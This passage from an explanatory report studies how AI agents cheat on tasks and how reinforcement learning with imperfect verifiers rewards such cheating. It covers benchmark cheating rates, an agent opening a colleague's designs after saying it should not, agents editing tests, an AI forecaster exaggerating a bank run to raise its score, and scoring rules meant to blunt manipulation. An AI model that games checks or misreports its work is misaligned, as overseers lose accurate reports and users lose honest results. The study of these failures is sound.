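Agents may also cheat out of habit, because training rewarded similar shortcuts. The LessWrong post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from the flexible pursuit of reward. It responds to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which describes cheating as quite common when agents work on very difficult tasks for a long time. According to the LessWrong post, the behaviour itself persists in such cases, whereas an agent pursuing reward would adapt when the behaviour stopped being useful.

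CheatBench includes chess and Go games in which the agent starts from a favourable position against another language model, so it could realistically win honestly. Grok 4.7 cheated in all of these games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 93%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did. Some agents evidently cheat even when their odds of winning honestly aren't low.

In another CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein, and the checker rejected its first seven designs. It then found a file of a colleague's designs and wrote that it should not look at them, because using them would misrepresent its abilities. In its next step, it opened the file. It is hard to describe this as a calculated choice, though one case isn't enough to show how often models act against their stated intentions.

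The software used to run a model can also affect how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of CheatBench's tool-based tasks with its maker's own software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative, although the tasks and planted shortcuts were the same. The difference could come from a habit that depends on familiar software, or from the instructions and tools that each program supplies.

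Varying how much an agent reasons does not settle whether it cheats from habit or calculation. If cheating were purely a habit, more time to think might prevent it, whereas a calculating agent might use the time to find more shortcuts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Habit and calculation can also be hard to tell apart in principle, since a habit learned where cheating was rewarded will look like calculation in similar situations.

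#### Unclear instructions

Some of what these studies count as cheating may be misunderstanding. In the standard prompt for their games, Roth and colleagues told agents that they had access to the user's files, and did not forbid reading any of them. Agents given ImpossibleBench's loosest prompt were told to follow the instructions and to pass all the tests. They could not do both, so an agent that chose the tests was disobeying one instruction to obey another.

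Misunderstanding the rules can't explain every case. Claude Opus 5 stated the rule correctly before breaking it. In SWE-Marathon, some agents wrote that they were not supposed to change certain files and then looked for a way to change them.

### Repetition and spread

An agent that has cheated once tends to do it again. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. The models often took several games to find the file containing the solution, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call this addictive. A simpler explanation is that once an agent has found the file, it doesn't have to search again, so cheating takes almost no effort.

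Cheating might also spread from one agent to another. An agent that saw another's shortcut wouldn't need to find its own, and it might conclude that such shortcuts are acceptable. In either case, testing agents one at a time would understate how much they would cheat in a group.

### What reduces cheating

A two-word instruction can make a large difference. Phan and colleagues added one of two reminders to their tasks, either "Don't cheat!" or a request that the agent solve the problem itself and submit its own work. The table gives average scores across the ten categories.

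| Model | No reminder | "Submit your own work" | "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

Cheating remained more common in some cases than the averages suggest. Even with "Don't cheat!" in its instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 opened a planted proof in 60% of the mathematics tasks. It is unclear why the reminders work. They may clarify what the user wants, or they may lead the agent to think somebody is checking, which would raise its estimate of d. If the second explanation is right, the reminders could become less effective once agents expect that nobody is checking.

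Prohibitions had similar but smaller effects elsewhere. In Roth and colleagues' games, all five models cheated less when told to follow the rules, and even less when explicitly forbidden to use hacks, but some cheating remained. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told agents not to use the particular shortcut available in each of eight settings. This nearly eliminated cheating in a task about recording sales but had only a slight effect on programming tasks. They point out that in practice nobody could list every shortcut in advance.

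The wording of a longer prompt can matter just as much. On ImpossibleBench's contest problems, a strict prompt told agents to stop if a test was wrong and not to write code just to pass it. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of tasks with a looser prompt and 1% with the strict one, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the larger software projects, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

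Allowing agents to give up greatly reduced cheating by some models. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for a human to step in, GPT-5's cheating on a set of impossible software tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found large reductions for models from OpenAI and xAI, and little change or a slight increase for the others. Their best result came from a data-entry task with one missing item. When agents were allowed to skip that item, Grok 4 made up an answer 7% of the time, and the other models did so no more than 3% of the time.

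An agent that aimed only to pass the test would gain nothing from this permission, because giving up doesn't pass it. So the large effect on GPT-5 and o3 suggests that much of their cheating came from having no acceptable way to report that a task was impossible. Some of the reduction may have occurred simply because an agent that asked for help could not cheat later in the same run. Agents with this option will also sometimes give up on tasks they could have finished, but Zhong and colleagues found that performance on the original, solvable tasks fell only slightly.

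Removing opportunities to cheat was more reliable than asking agents not to cheat. Thaman restricted access to files and tightened the checks, which lowered the average cheating rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with no significant loss of honest performance. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they could no longer see what their code had to do. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored most of their performance on ordinary tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that recognised a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

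## Training AI on problems it rarely solves

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely, so a shortcut that earns a reward can become a habit without any calculation that it is worthwhile. The danger is greatest on problems the model rarely solves, because there are few correct answers to reward instead.

### How a verifier trains a model

A language model chooses its answers partly at random, so it can get a question right once and wrong the next time. The probabilities depend on its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. To train the model by reinforcement learning, developers need a set of problems and a verifier, such as a program that runs tests on a piece of code. Training then repeats four steps:

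1. The model attempts the same problem several times, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a 1 if it accepts the answer and a 0 if it does not.
3. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others become less likely.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, consider eight attempts at a maths problem. If all eight are wrong, or all eight are right, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. Hard problems therefore often stay unsolved for a long time and then are solved quite suddenly, as *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) describes. The first accepted attempt matters a lot, and the verifier may have accepted it by mistake.

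Nobody in this process checks whether the condition for acting is met. Producing the shortcut once by chance is enough, even if the model has no information that a verifier exists or that its answer is wrong. The cost of the act, c, matters mainly because a model is more likely to produce a simple shortcut by chance than a complicated one.

### The hacked share

Let p_G be the chance that an attempt is correct and p_H the chance that it is wrong but the verifier accepts it anyway. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the pass rate is p_G + p_H, and the hacked share, the fraction of accepted attempts that do not really solve the problem, is

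p_H/(p_H + p_G).

The table keeps p_H at 0.001, or one attempt in a thousand, and varies the difficulty of the problem.

| Chance of a correct answer, p_G | Accepted per million attempts | Correct among those | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 201,000 | 200,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 1,010 | 10 | 99% |

As with forced wins in betting, only the number of honest successes changes from row to row. A developer who checked the verifier on fairly easy problems would find one bad acceptance in 200 and might reasonably decide it was good enough. But on the hardest problems, almost everything the same verifier rewarded would be a mistake.

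In practice, p_H also varies with difficulty. A wrong program may be less likely to pass the tests for a hard problem, and if p_H fell in proportion to p_G, the hacked share would stay the same. But some shortcuts, such as rewriting the test file, work equally well however hard the problem is.

### How much one rare success counts

Many developers use a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts a fraction f of the attempts, the average is f and the standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). An accepted attempt therefore gets the weight

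(1 − f)/√(f(1 − f)) = √((1 − f)/f).

This is 1 when half of the attempts pass and about 3.9 when one in sixteen does.

Several methods, including Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), the leave-one-out method RLOO and the older REINFORCE method with a baseline, don't divide by the standard deviation. They give an accepted attempt a weight of 1 − f, apart from a constant factor. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which every attempt received the same mark. MaxRL, from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divides by the average instead, which favours rare successes even more.

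| Accepted attempts in a group of 16 | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.94 | 15 |

For any given problem, all three methods give correct answers and wrongly accepted answers the same weight, so the division does not directly favour cheating. But it shifts training towards very easy and very hard problems, and a larger share of the accepted answers to the hardest problems may be wrong. Bay and Yearick calculated that, in a collection of about 216,000 maths problems, very easy and very hard problems provide 24.7% of the training signal with the division, up from 13.9% without it.

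The choice of formula may matter little in short training runs. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared several of these formulas on a billion-parameter model and found only small differences after 80 steps. Leaving out the division would not prevent the problem anyway, because a lone accepted mistake still gets nearly the largest weight Dr. GRPO can give.

### Whether training spreads mistakes or only inherits them

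Researchers disagree about what happens to wrong answers that a verifier accepts. Some experiments suggest that a trained model cheats only in ways the original model already did, while others show rare cheating becoming more common until it dominates.

#### Evidence that models inherit their mistakes

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on basic Python problems and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of normal training, though the margin of error allows for a loss of about three points. Random errors like these tend to average out because a wrong program that passes once will probably fail the next time, whereas a gap in the tests lets the same wrong program pass every time.

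In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the effect of tests that accept some wrong programs. Zhang trained small models on 250 Python tasks, using the original three or so tests per task in some runs and about a hundred different ones in others. The weaker tests inflated the reward by about 8 points, but on new tasks the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points. Wrongly accepted programs made up about the same share of the reward at the start and end of training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. This is good evidence against runaway cheating in these conditions, but the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only 400 steps.

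#### Evidence that training amplifies them

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine given numbers into a target number. The models could cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test so that it always reported success. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the models that had not cheated, but first trained them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2% of these solutions were cheats. After reinforcement learning, one model cheated 96% of the time, though another of similar size hardly ever did.

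The cheats got into the examples through the selection effect in the table above. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct solution, and the researchers kept every solution that passed the test. Cheats therefore probably made up a larger share of the examples kept for the problems that were hardest for o4-mini.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a verifier that also accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to begin with it, and their accuracy improved but levelled off below normal. With "python", they learned to write code and make up its output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Phrases that were rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers usually became rarer. But these models initially solved about a fifth of the problems, so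 rare phrases faced strong competition from correct answers. A rare shortcut would face much less competition on a problem that a model solves once in 100,000 attempts.

### Filtering and amplification in one model

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) produced both results in one small model by changing how many problems accepted the same wrong answer.

#### Training as a filter

Developers often penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. All accepted answers have the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. A model that originally gave a correct answer 2% of the time and an accepted wrong one 1% of the time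 might end up giving them 60% and 30% of the time, so one third of its accepted answers would still be wrong.

Filtering can still do a lot of damage on hard problems. If a model starts with a 0.00001 chance of giving the correct answer and a 0.001 chance of using the shortcut, then once it learns to pass every time, it will use the shortcut 99% of the time. The shortcut already made up 99% of passing answers before training, but the model used it in only 0.1% of all attempts.

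Pure filtering can also raise the hacked share across a whole set of problems while leaving it unchanged on each one. For example, one problem might have a p_G of 0.5 and another a p_G of 0.00001, both with a p_H of 0.001. Before training, nearly all accepted answers come from the easy problem, and only 0.4% of the total are hacked. Once the model passes both problems every time, each supplies half of the accepted answers, and about 50% of the total are hacked. This is why Li and colleagues calculated the share for each problem separately before averaging.

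#### When a wrong answer grows

Real training differs from this theory because a model uses the same parameters for every problem. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one problem can do the same on others.

Suppose the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer on a fraction u of the problems, and the model's pass rate is v on all of them. Where the verifier accepts the answer, its reward is 1 − v above average, and where the verifier rejects it, its reward is v below average. If the model gives this answer equally often on every problem, and each update affects all problems equally, the net push is proportional to

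u(1 − v) − (1 − u)v = u − v.

The wrong answer therefore becomes more common if u, the fraction of problems where it is accepted, is larger than the pass rate. When those simplifying assumptions fail, u becomes a weighted fraction, with each problem weighted by how often the model gives the wrong answer there and how strongly an update on that problem carries over to the others.

This makes sets of hard problems especially vulnerable. If the model passes only 2% of the time, training makes a wrong answer with a weighted acceptance of 5% more likely. Once the pass rate is above 5%, training makes the same answer less likely. However, the formula covers only one of the ways problems affect each other, and Li and colleagues found that the other effects can be about as large. The formula indicates a direction of change but can't predict exactly where training will end.

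#### The multiplication experiment

The test used 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and a tiny model that could give any two-digit answer. On each problem the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, and in others it was shared by groups of problems, with as many as all 64 in a group. The number of errors in the verifier was the same in every run. Before training, the model was right 44% of the time and its hacked share was about 13%.

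When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, the hacked share fell to 2.5% and accuracy rose to 97%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the hacked share averaged 16% and accuracy reached only 84%. The ten runs behind that average varied widely, and in a typical run the hacked share ended slightly below where it began.

The results depended heavily on the size of each training step and on whether training used Adam or plain gradient descent, two common ways of turning the training signal into changes to the parameters. The table shows the approximate change in the hacked share, in percentage points.

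| Training method | Separate wrong answers | One wrong answer for all 64 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, step size 0.001 | −10 | +3 |
| Adam, step size 0.003 | −10 | +60 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −10 | +66 |
| Plain gradient descent | −8 | +87 |

At Adam's two largest step sizes, even the separate wrong answers grew in all ten runs, so whether cheating rises above its original level depends on the step size. But at every step size except one, where training broke down, a wrong answer ended up more common when more problems accepted it. When each problem had its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference, which is strong evidence that the effect comes from shared parameters.

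A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model brought training back towards the filter, but sometimes made the results worse. With separate wrong answers, the hacked share stayed at its original level instead of falling, and final accuracy dropped from 98% to 82%.

Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted both kinds of wrong answer. One removed the shared wrong answer and the other removed all the separate ones. Each removed 64 errors. Removing the shared answer left accuracy higher than removing the separate ones did, by 8 points at the smaller step size and 38 points at the larger one. A developer with limited time should therefore start by fixing the mistakes that the model makes on many problems and the verifier accepts.

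This may explain why the earlier studies disagree. Each gap in Zhang's tests was specific to one task, whereas a model that can rewrite the test file can cheat on every problem. But nobody has measured the weighted acceptance in either study. Zhang's wrong programs also mostly held steady, while the isolated wrong answers in the multiplication experiment usually declined. The multiplication model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had deliberately taught it the wrong answers.

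### What the verifier's record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when the hacked share grows if training proceeds in extremely small steps. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which to change the parameters to raise the chance of an accepted wrong answer, a correct answer and a rejected answer as fast as possible, and let q be the hacked share. The share grows exactly when

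(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q|s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it is larger when more of the accepted answers are already wrong, because those answers then supply more of the training signal. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones favour accepted wrong answers even more. For example, if a verifier checks only the last two digits of an answer, a model may learn to get only those digits right. The first term is negative if learning to solve the problem properly makes the model less likely to use the shortcut.

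The pass rate can rise while the model gets worse. If the pass rate goes from 40% to 50% while the share of passes that are hacked goes from 30% to 50%, the chance of a correct answer falls from 28% to 25%. In simulations of a simple choice problem, the model kept improving when the hacked share started at 10%. With a starting share of 30%, the model improved at first and then got worse, and with 50% it got worse throughout.

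The training record is not enough to tell whether the accepted answers are correct. It contains the problems, the attempts, the verifier's marks and everything that can be calculated from them, including the model's parameters. If a verifier accepts 1,000 answers, all of them might be correct, or 300 of them might be wrong. The verifier gives the same marks in both cases, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. Any alarm based on that record must therefore go off equally often in both cases. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only this record can reliably tell which accepted answers are wrong, or guarantee to reduce the wrong answers without also reducing the correct ones.

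When reward on a hard problem suddenly jumps, the reward curve looks the same whether the model has learned to solve the problem or has found a way around it. A programmer who reads the accepted code may well be able to tell which happened, using knowledge of the task that the record doesn't contain. The proof rules out detection from the record alone, but people, extra tests or another model could still check the answers.

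### Adding audits to training

An audit of accepted answers can find the wrong ones. The simplest way to use it is to train the model to make those answers less likely, but this can also make correct answers less likely, because both may depend on the same parameters. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change how fast the pass rate is rising. If the remaining correction lowers the chance of an accepted wrong answer, it raises the chance of a correct one by the same amount.

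They tested this on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each problem included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% wrong answers that it rejected. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct. After training with an audit of every accepted answer, 97.2% were correct, and with an audit of one in four, 95.2% were.

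That is an impressive result for an audit rate of one in four, but the task was favourable because the cheats all followed much the same pattern, so catching some of them helped against the rest. The mathematical guarantee assumes that audits cover every wrong answer the verifier might accept, and that the verifier never rejects a correct one.

Auditing may take little work on problems the model rarely solves, because there are few accepted answers to check. In the last row of the table of hacked shares, a million attempts produce 1,010 accepted answers. Auditing all of them would stop the shortcut from spreading, but it would leave only ten correct answers to learn from, so it wouldn't do much to help the model solve the problem.

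Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one for some training steps. Using it once every ten steps largely rescued the runs that had levelled off. With the "python" shortcut, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required using the perfect verifier every second step. In the runs that recovered, the models usually kept using the shortcut but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. A perfect verifier is realistic for arithmetic and for mathematics that a proof checker can settle, but checking most other work takes much more effort.

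### Rewarding the best of many attempts

Some developers want training to favour rare successes. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to improve models more on easy problems than on hard ones, according to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026). If a user can run a model many times and keep the best answer, one success in a hundred attempts may be enough.

The usual measure of success on problems a model rarely solves is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a small increase in p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. With eight attempts, this factor is about 7.5 when p is 1% and 0.06 when p is 50%. Training on pass@8 therefore rewards a small increase in p about 120 times as much on a problem the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves half the time. *Pass@K Policy Optimization*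 (2025) argues that rewarding the best attempt instead of the average one keeps a model's answers varied, which helps it solve more problems.

MaxRL works in a similar way. It adds pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on. *RL2ML* (2026) shows that, with enough terms, this sum gives each problem a weight of 1/p. In tests on mazes and school mathematics, models trained with MaxRL solved a larger share of their training problems at least once than models trained with GRPO or RLOO.

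The "best" attempt, however, is the one that the verifier gives the highest reward. If each attempt has a 0.00001 chance of being correct (p_G) and a 0.001 chance of being wrong but accepted (p_H), a thousand attempts have a 64% chance of including one that the verifier accepts and a 1% chance of including one that is correct. More attempts do not help to tell the two apart, because there are still about a hundred accepted wrong answers for every correct one.

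Training on pass@k would weight this problem heavily, and almost all of that weight would reinforce the shortcut. It would also limit how common the shortcut becomes, because once the model passes half the time, pass@8 gives further improvement only a sixteenth of the weight that ordinary training does. But the pressure to find a correct answer also mostly disappears, since the shortcut already passes the verifier.

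*Beyond Variance* (2026) takes the idea further and trains on only two problems at a time, a hard one that the model occasionally solves and an easy one that it occasionally gets wrong. This makes good use of scarce data if the rare successes are real. But if the verifier has accepted a wrong answer, that answer becomes one of the main things the model learns from.

### Partial credit

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from before it can solve a problem completely. For a programming task, the reward might be the share of tests that the program passes. An honest attempt that passes some tests would then earn something, so a cheat that passes them all would have a smaller advantage over it.

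Partial credit can help only a little. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one cheats and passes every test, while seven honest programs pass 20%, 30%, 40%, 40%, 50%, 50% and 60% of the tests. With an all-or-nothing reward, GRPO gives the cheat a weight of 2.6 and each honest attempt −0.4. With partial credit, the cheat still gets 2.3, while the best honest program gets 0.5 and the worst gets −1.3. Training now favours better honest programs over worse ones, but it still favours the cheat most. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that partial credit delayed cheating slightly but not significantly, whereas training on easier problems made cheating less common.

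Partial credit can also teach a model to collect the partial reward without trying to solve the problem. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a model received a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The model often submitted programs that printed something like "0" without attempting the problem, and it fully solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward.

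This is likely on hard problems, where an honest attempt can earn less on average than printing "0", which earns 0.2 every time. If half of a model's honest programs crash and a fraction s solve the problem, an honest attempt earns an average of s + 0.2(0.5 − s), which is more than 0.2 only if s is above 12.5%. Below that, printing "0" earns more, so this kind of partial credit fails on the problems where it seems most needed.

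Developers can shrink the part of the reward that is easy to get. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure, so a program that passes half the tests before failing earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. *Beyond Binary* (2026) gives tests different weights because some are much harder than others. Both changes reduce the reward for trivial programs, but a program that passes every test by cheating still earns the full reward.

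Whether partial credit helps also depends on what it measures. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a model to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked an action. They could calculate exactly which facts had decided each case, and a reward based on that calculation raised the quality of the explanations from 0.73 to 0.87 out of 1. Another reward was based only on whether the facts in the explanation were enough to settle the decision. With that reward, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case listing eight facts when only three mattered. Its reward reached 0.94 while the true quality fell to 0.67.

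An all-or-nothing reward for naming the right decision did not cause padding, but the model got the decision right almost immediately, and 137 of the 150 training steps taught it nothing.

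## Payment rules that remove the profit from causing the event

A sponsor who pays for forecasts, discoveries or solved problems can choose how the payment depends on the result. Some rules pay far less than others to a person who causes or fakes the result. If no rule reduces that payment enough, the sponsor has to check results before paying.

### Paying for forecasts

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a forecaster's payment based on the probability stated and the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment is b ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, ln is the natural logarithm, and b sets the size of the stakes. With b = 100, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 20% chance expects a score of −50 from saying so, −54 from saying 10% and −59 from saying 40%. Whatever the forecaster believes, reporting that belief gives the highest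 expected score. The scores are never positive, so the sponsor adds a fixed fee.

Paying many forecasters separately is expensive. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a cheaper version in which people take turns changing one public forecast. Each person receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the one it replaces. Moving the forecast from p to q earns b ln(q/p) if the event occurs and b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it does not, where b sets the size of the payments. With b = 100, someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% gains 69 if the event occurs and loses 12 if it does not. Because each person pays the previous person's score, the sponsor pays only the difference between the scores of the first and last forecasts, however many people take part. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock,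 2010) calls this the de facto standard for automated prediction markets and names Yahoo and Microsoft among its users.

A person who can force the event will move the public forecast to almost 100% and collect nearly b ln(1/p). The table compares this payment with what the same control is worth under the plain score.

| Base chance p | Gain from forcing the event, public forecast | Gain from forcing the event, plain score |
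|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 33 |
| 0.01 | 461 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 921 | 0.1 |

Under the plain score, a forecaster can earn at most zero, by being certain and right. An honest forecast of 1% has an expected score of −5.6, because the event rarely happens and the score is close to zero when it doesn't. Controlling the event can therefore add at most 5.6, which is b times the entropy of the forecast, a measure of how uncertain the outcome is. With a public forecast, the person who forces the event is paid their own score minus the old forecast's score. An old forecast of 1% scores −461 when the event occurs, so forcing the event can earn up to 461.

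With a public forecast, advance knowledge would also be worth 5.6. A person who learned the outcome early, but couldn't change it, would earn 461 one time in a hundred and about 1 the rest of the time, which averages 5.6. Hanson gives b times the entropy, here 5.6, as the most a sponsor should expect to pay if the first forecast reflects the sponsor's own beliefs. If somebody can force the event, the sponsor would pay 461, about eighty times as much.

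Still, 461 is much less than the 9,900 that a fixed-odds bet of 100 would gain at the same base chance. It is also the most the sponsor can lose. Opening more accounts does not raise this maximum, although it can get around a limit on each customer's stake. A manipulator may win more than 461, but the extra comes from other traders who keep pushing the forecast back down.

The plain score also has a weakness, which is that someone who can prevent the event gains as much as someone who can cause it, since either can make the outcome certain. At even odds the temptation to cause the event and the temptation to prevent it are both 69, though the sponsor may care a great deal whether it happens.

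### Rules that never reward harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for scoring rules under which a forecaster never gains by harming the principal, who pays for the forecasts. They call such rules "principal-aligned". They mention the familiar worry about markets on terrorist attacks, and add that a company's internal market on a product release may encourage sabotage.

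One way to get this effect is to add a bonus that every forecaster receives if the harm does not happen. The bonus does not depend on anyone's forecast, so honest forecasting is still the best strategy. Suppose the public forecast for an act of sabotage is 1% and b is 100. An employee who plans to raise the forecast and then commit the sabotage can earn up to 461. If the bonus is 465, an employee who leaves things alone has a 99% chance of receiving it. That chance is worth about the same as the most the plan could earn, so the plan no longer pays.

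This bonus is too small for an employee who has already moved the forecast to 99%, perhaps honestly. That employee would gain 460 if the sabotage happened and lose 460 if it didn't, so removing the temptation would take a bonus of about 920.

The bonuses are expensive because any of the ten employees might be the saboteur, so all ten need one. The company pays 4,650 in the ordinary case where nothing goes wrong, whereas the simple public forecast would have cost it at most 461 in total. Shi and colleagues prove that, in general, a rule for n forecasters that never rewards harm costs on the order of n times as much, in the worst case, as a rule that may reward it. They find a similar result when the forecasters' possible actions are restricted or when it is uncertain which outcomes the principal prefers.

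The company could instead fine everyone if the sabotage happens. That gives the same incentive and costs the company nothing, but few people would volunteer forecasts if they might have to pay for somebody else's crime. The bonus may be worth paying for a small group whose members could all do serious damage, but it is unworkable for a public market with thousands of traders.

### Employees who can speed up or delay a project

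Inside a company, the people forecasting a project are often the people working on it. Ottaviani and Sørensen model employees who bet on a project and can also push it towards success or failure. In their model, the reward for a small push is proportional to the gap between the employee's own estimate of the chance of success and the market price. Employees who agree with the price hold no net bet, so they don't push the project either way.

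Suppose two equally cautious employees put the chance of a project finishing on time at 30% and 10%. With a plausible degree of caution, the market price settles at about 18%. Their bets then leave the pessimist about $67 better off if the project is late, and the optimist about $67 better off if it is on time. A bonus of $68 for finishing on time would remove the pessimist's reason to cause delay. But cautious employees would bet on a late finish to insure themselves against losing the bonus. In this model, that lowers the price from 18% to about 10%, which makes the forecast worse.

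Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, found payment rules that keep the forecast honest and the work fast when a worker performs a task and a manager predicts how long it will take. Paying only for accuracy fails because the worker can hold back finished work until the predicted day. If the payment is 400 minus the square of the error in days, a worker who takes eight days to finish a job predicted to take ten gets 396 for handing it in at once and 400 for waiting until day ten. The worker and manager can also agree in advance on a slow schedule and keep to it exactly.

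Their solution adds a charge for each day the task takes. For tasks of at most 20 days, one version pays

400 − 40t + 2rt − r²,

where t is the actual number of days and r is the prediction. The r terms are largest on average when r equals the expected number of days, so an honest prediction is still best. But when r is 10, the worker now gets 140 for finishing in eight days and 100 for finishing in ten. If worker and manager both receive this payment, they have nothing to gain by colluding.

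Bacon and colleagues assume that a worker can hide finished work but cannot pass off unfinished work as complete. Their rule therefore covers people who influence the event but not people who falsify the record of it.

People can also collude without an agreement. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* models a market in which Alice and Bob each cast a vote and the payout depends on the average vote. Alice trades first. If she moves the price from 50% to 80% under the logarithmic rule, Bob does best by moving it to 100% and voting yes. With b = 100, she earns 47 and he earns 22. If she moved the price any higher, he would earn more by returning it to 50% and voting no. So she stops at 80%, whatever she privately knows about the question, and outsiders learn very little from the price. In an example with a similar rule, the same thing happens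 whenever Bob has more than about a 5% chance of trading.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome. In an example from Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2026), a forecast of Covid-19 cases triggers a lockdown, which reduces the number of cases. Publishing a number takes no effort, so the cost of the act, c, is zero for such a forecaster.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the prediction alarms them. In the paper's formula, a prediction of 10% leads to a true chance of 10%, and a prediction of 90% leads to a true chance of 90%. Both honest predictions earn the same logarithmic score on average, so the score gives the AI no reason to prefer the one that makes a run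 less likely.

The highest-scoring prediction is even worse. With b = 100, their formula gives an honest prediction of either 10% or 90% a score of about −33. Predicting 97% makes the true chance about 94% and scores −25, the highest score available. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore exaggerates the danger and makes the run very likely, because predictions score better when the outcome is closer to certain.

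Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a yes-or-no event, a well-chosen scoring rule can bring predictions as close to honest as the sponsor likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly predictions affect the outcome. However, the stakes become very uneven. If each point added to the prediction moves the true chance by at most half a point, and the sponsor wants errors within one percentage point, their rule penalises a mistake near 67% about 65 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can get arbitrarily close to honesty. Even a rule that secures honesty may reward one honest prediction more than another, such as the 90% more than the 10%.

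Another approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for the effect of the prediction. The system predicts a chance, observes what chance that prediction would produce, predicts that instead, and repeats. In the bank example, a first guess of 50% falls to 10%, and a first guess of 70% rises to 90%. The final prediction matches the chance it produces, and nobody aimed for a bank run, but the first guess may still determine whether one happens.

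#### Forecasters who compete

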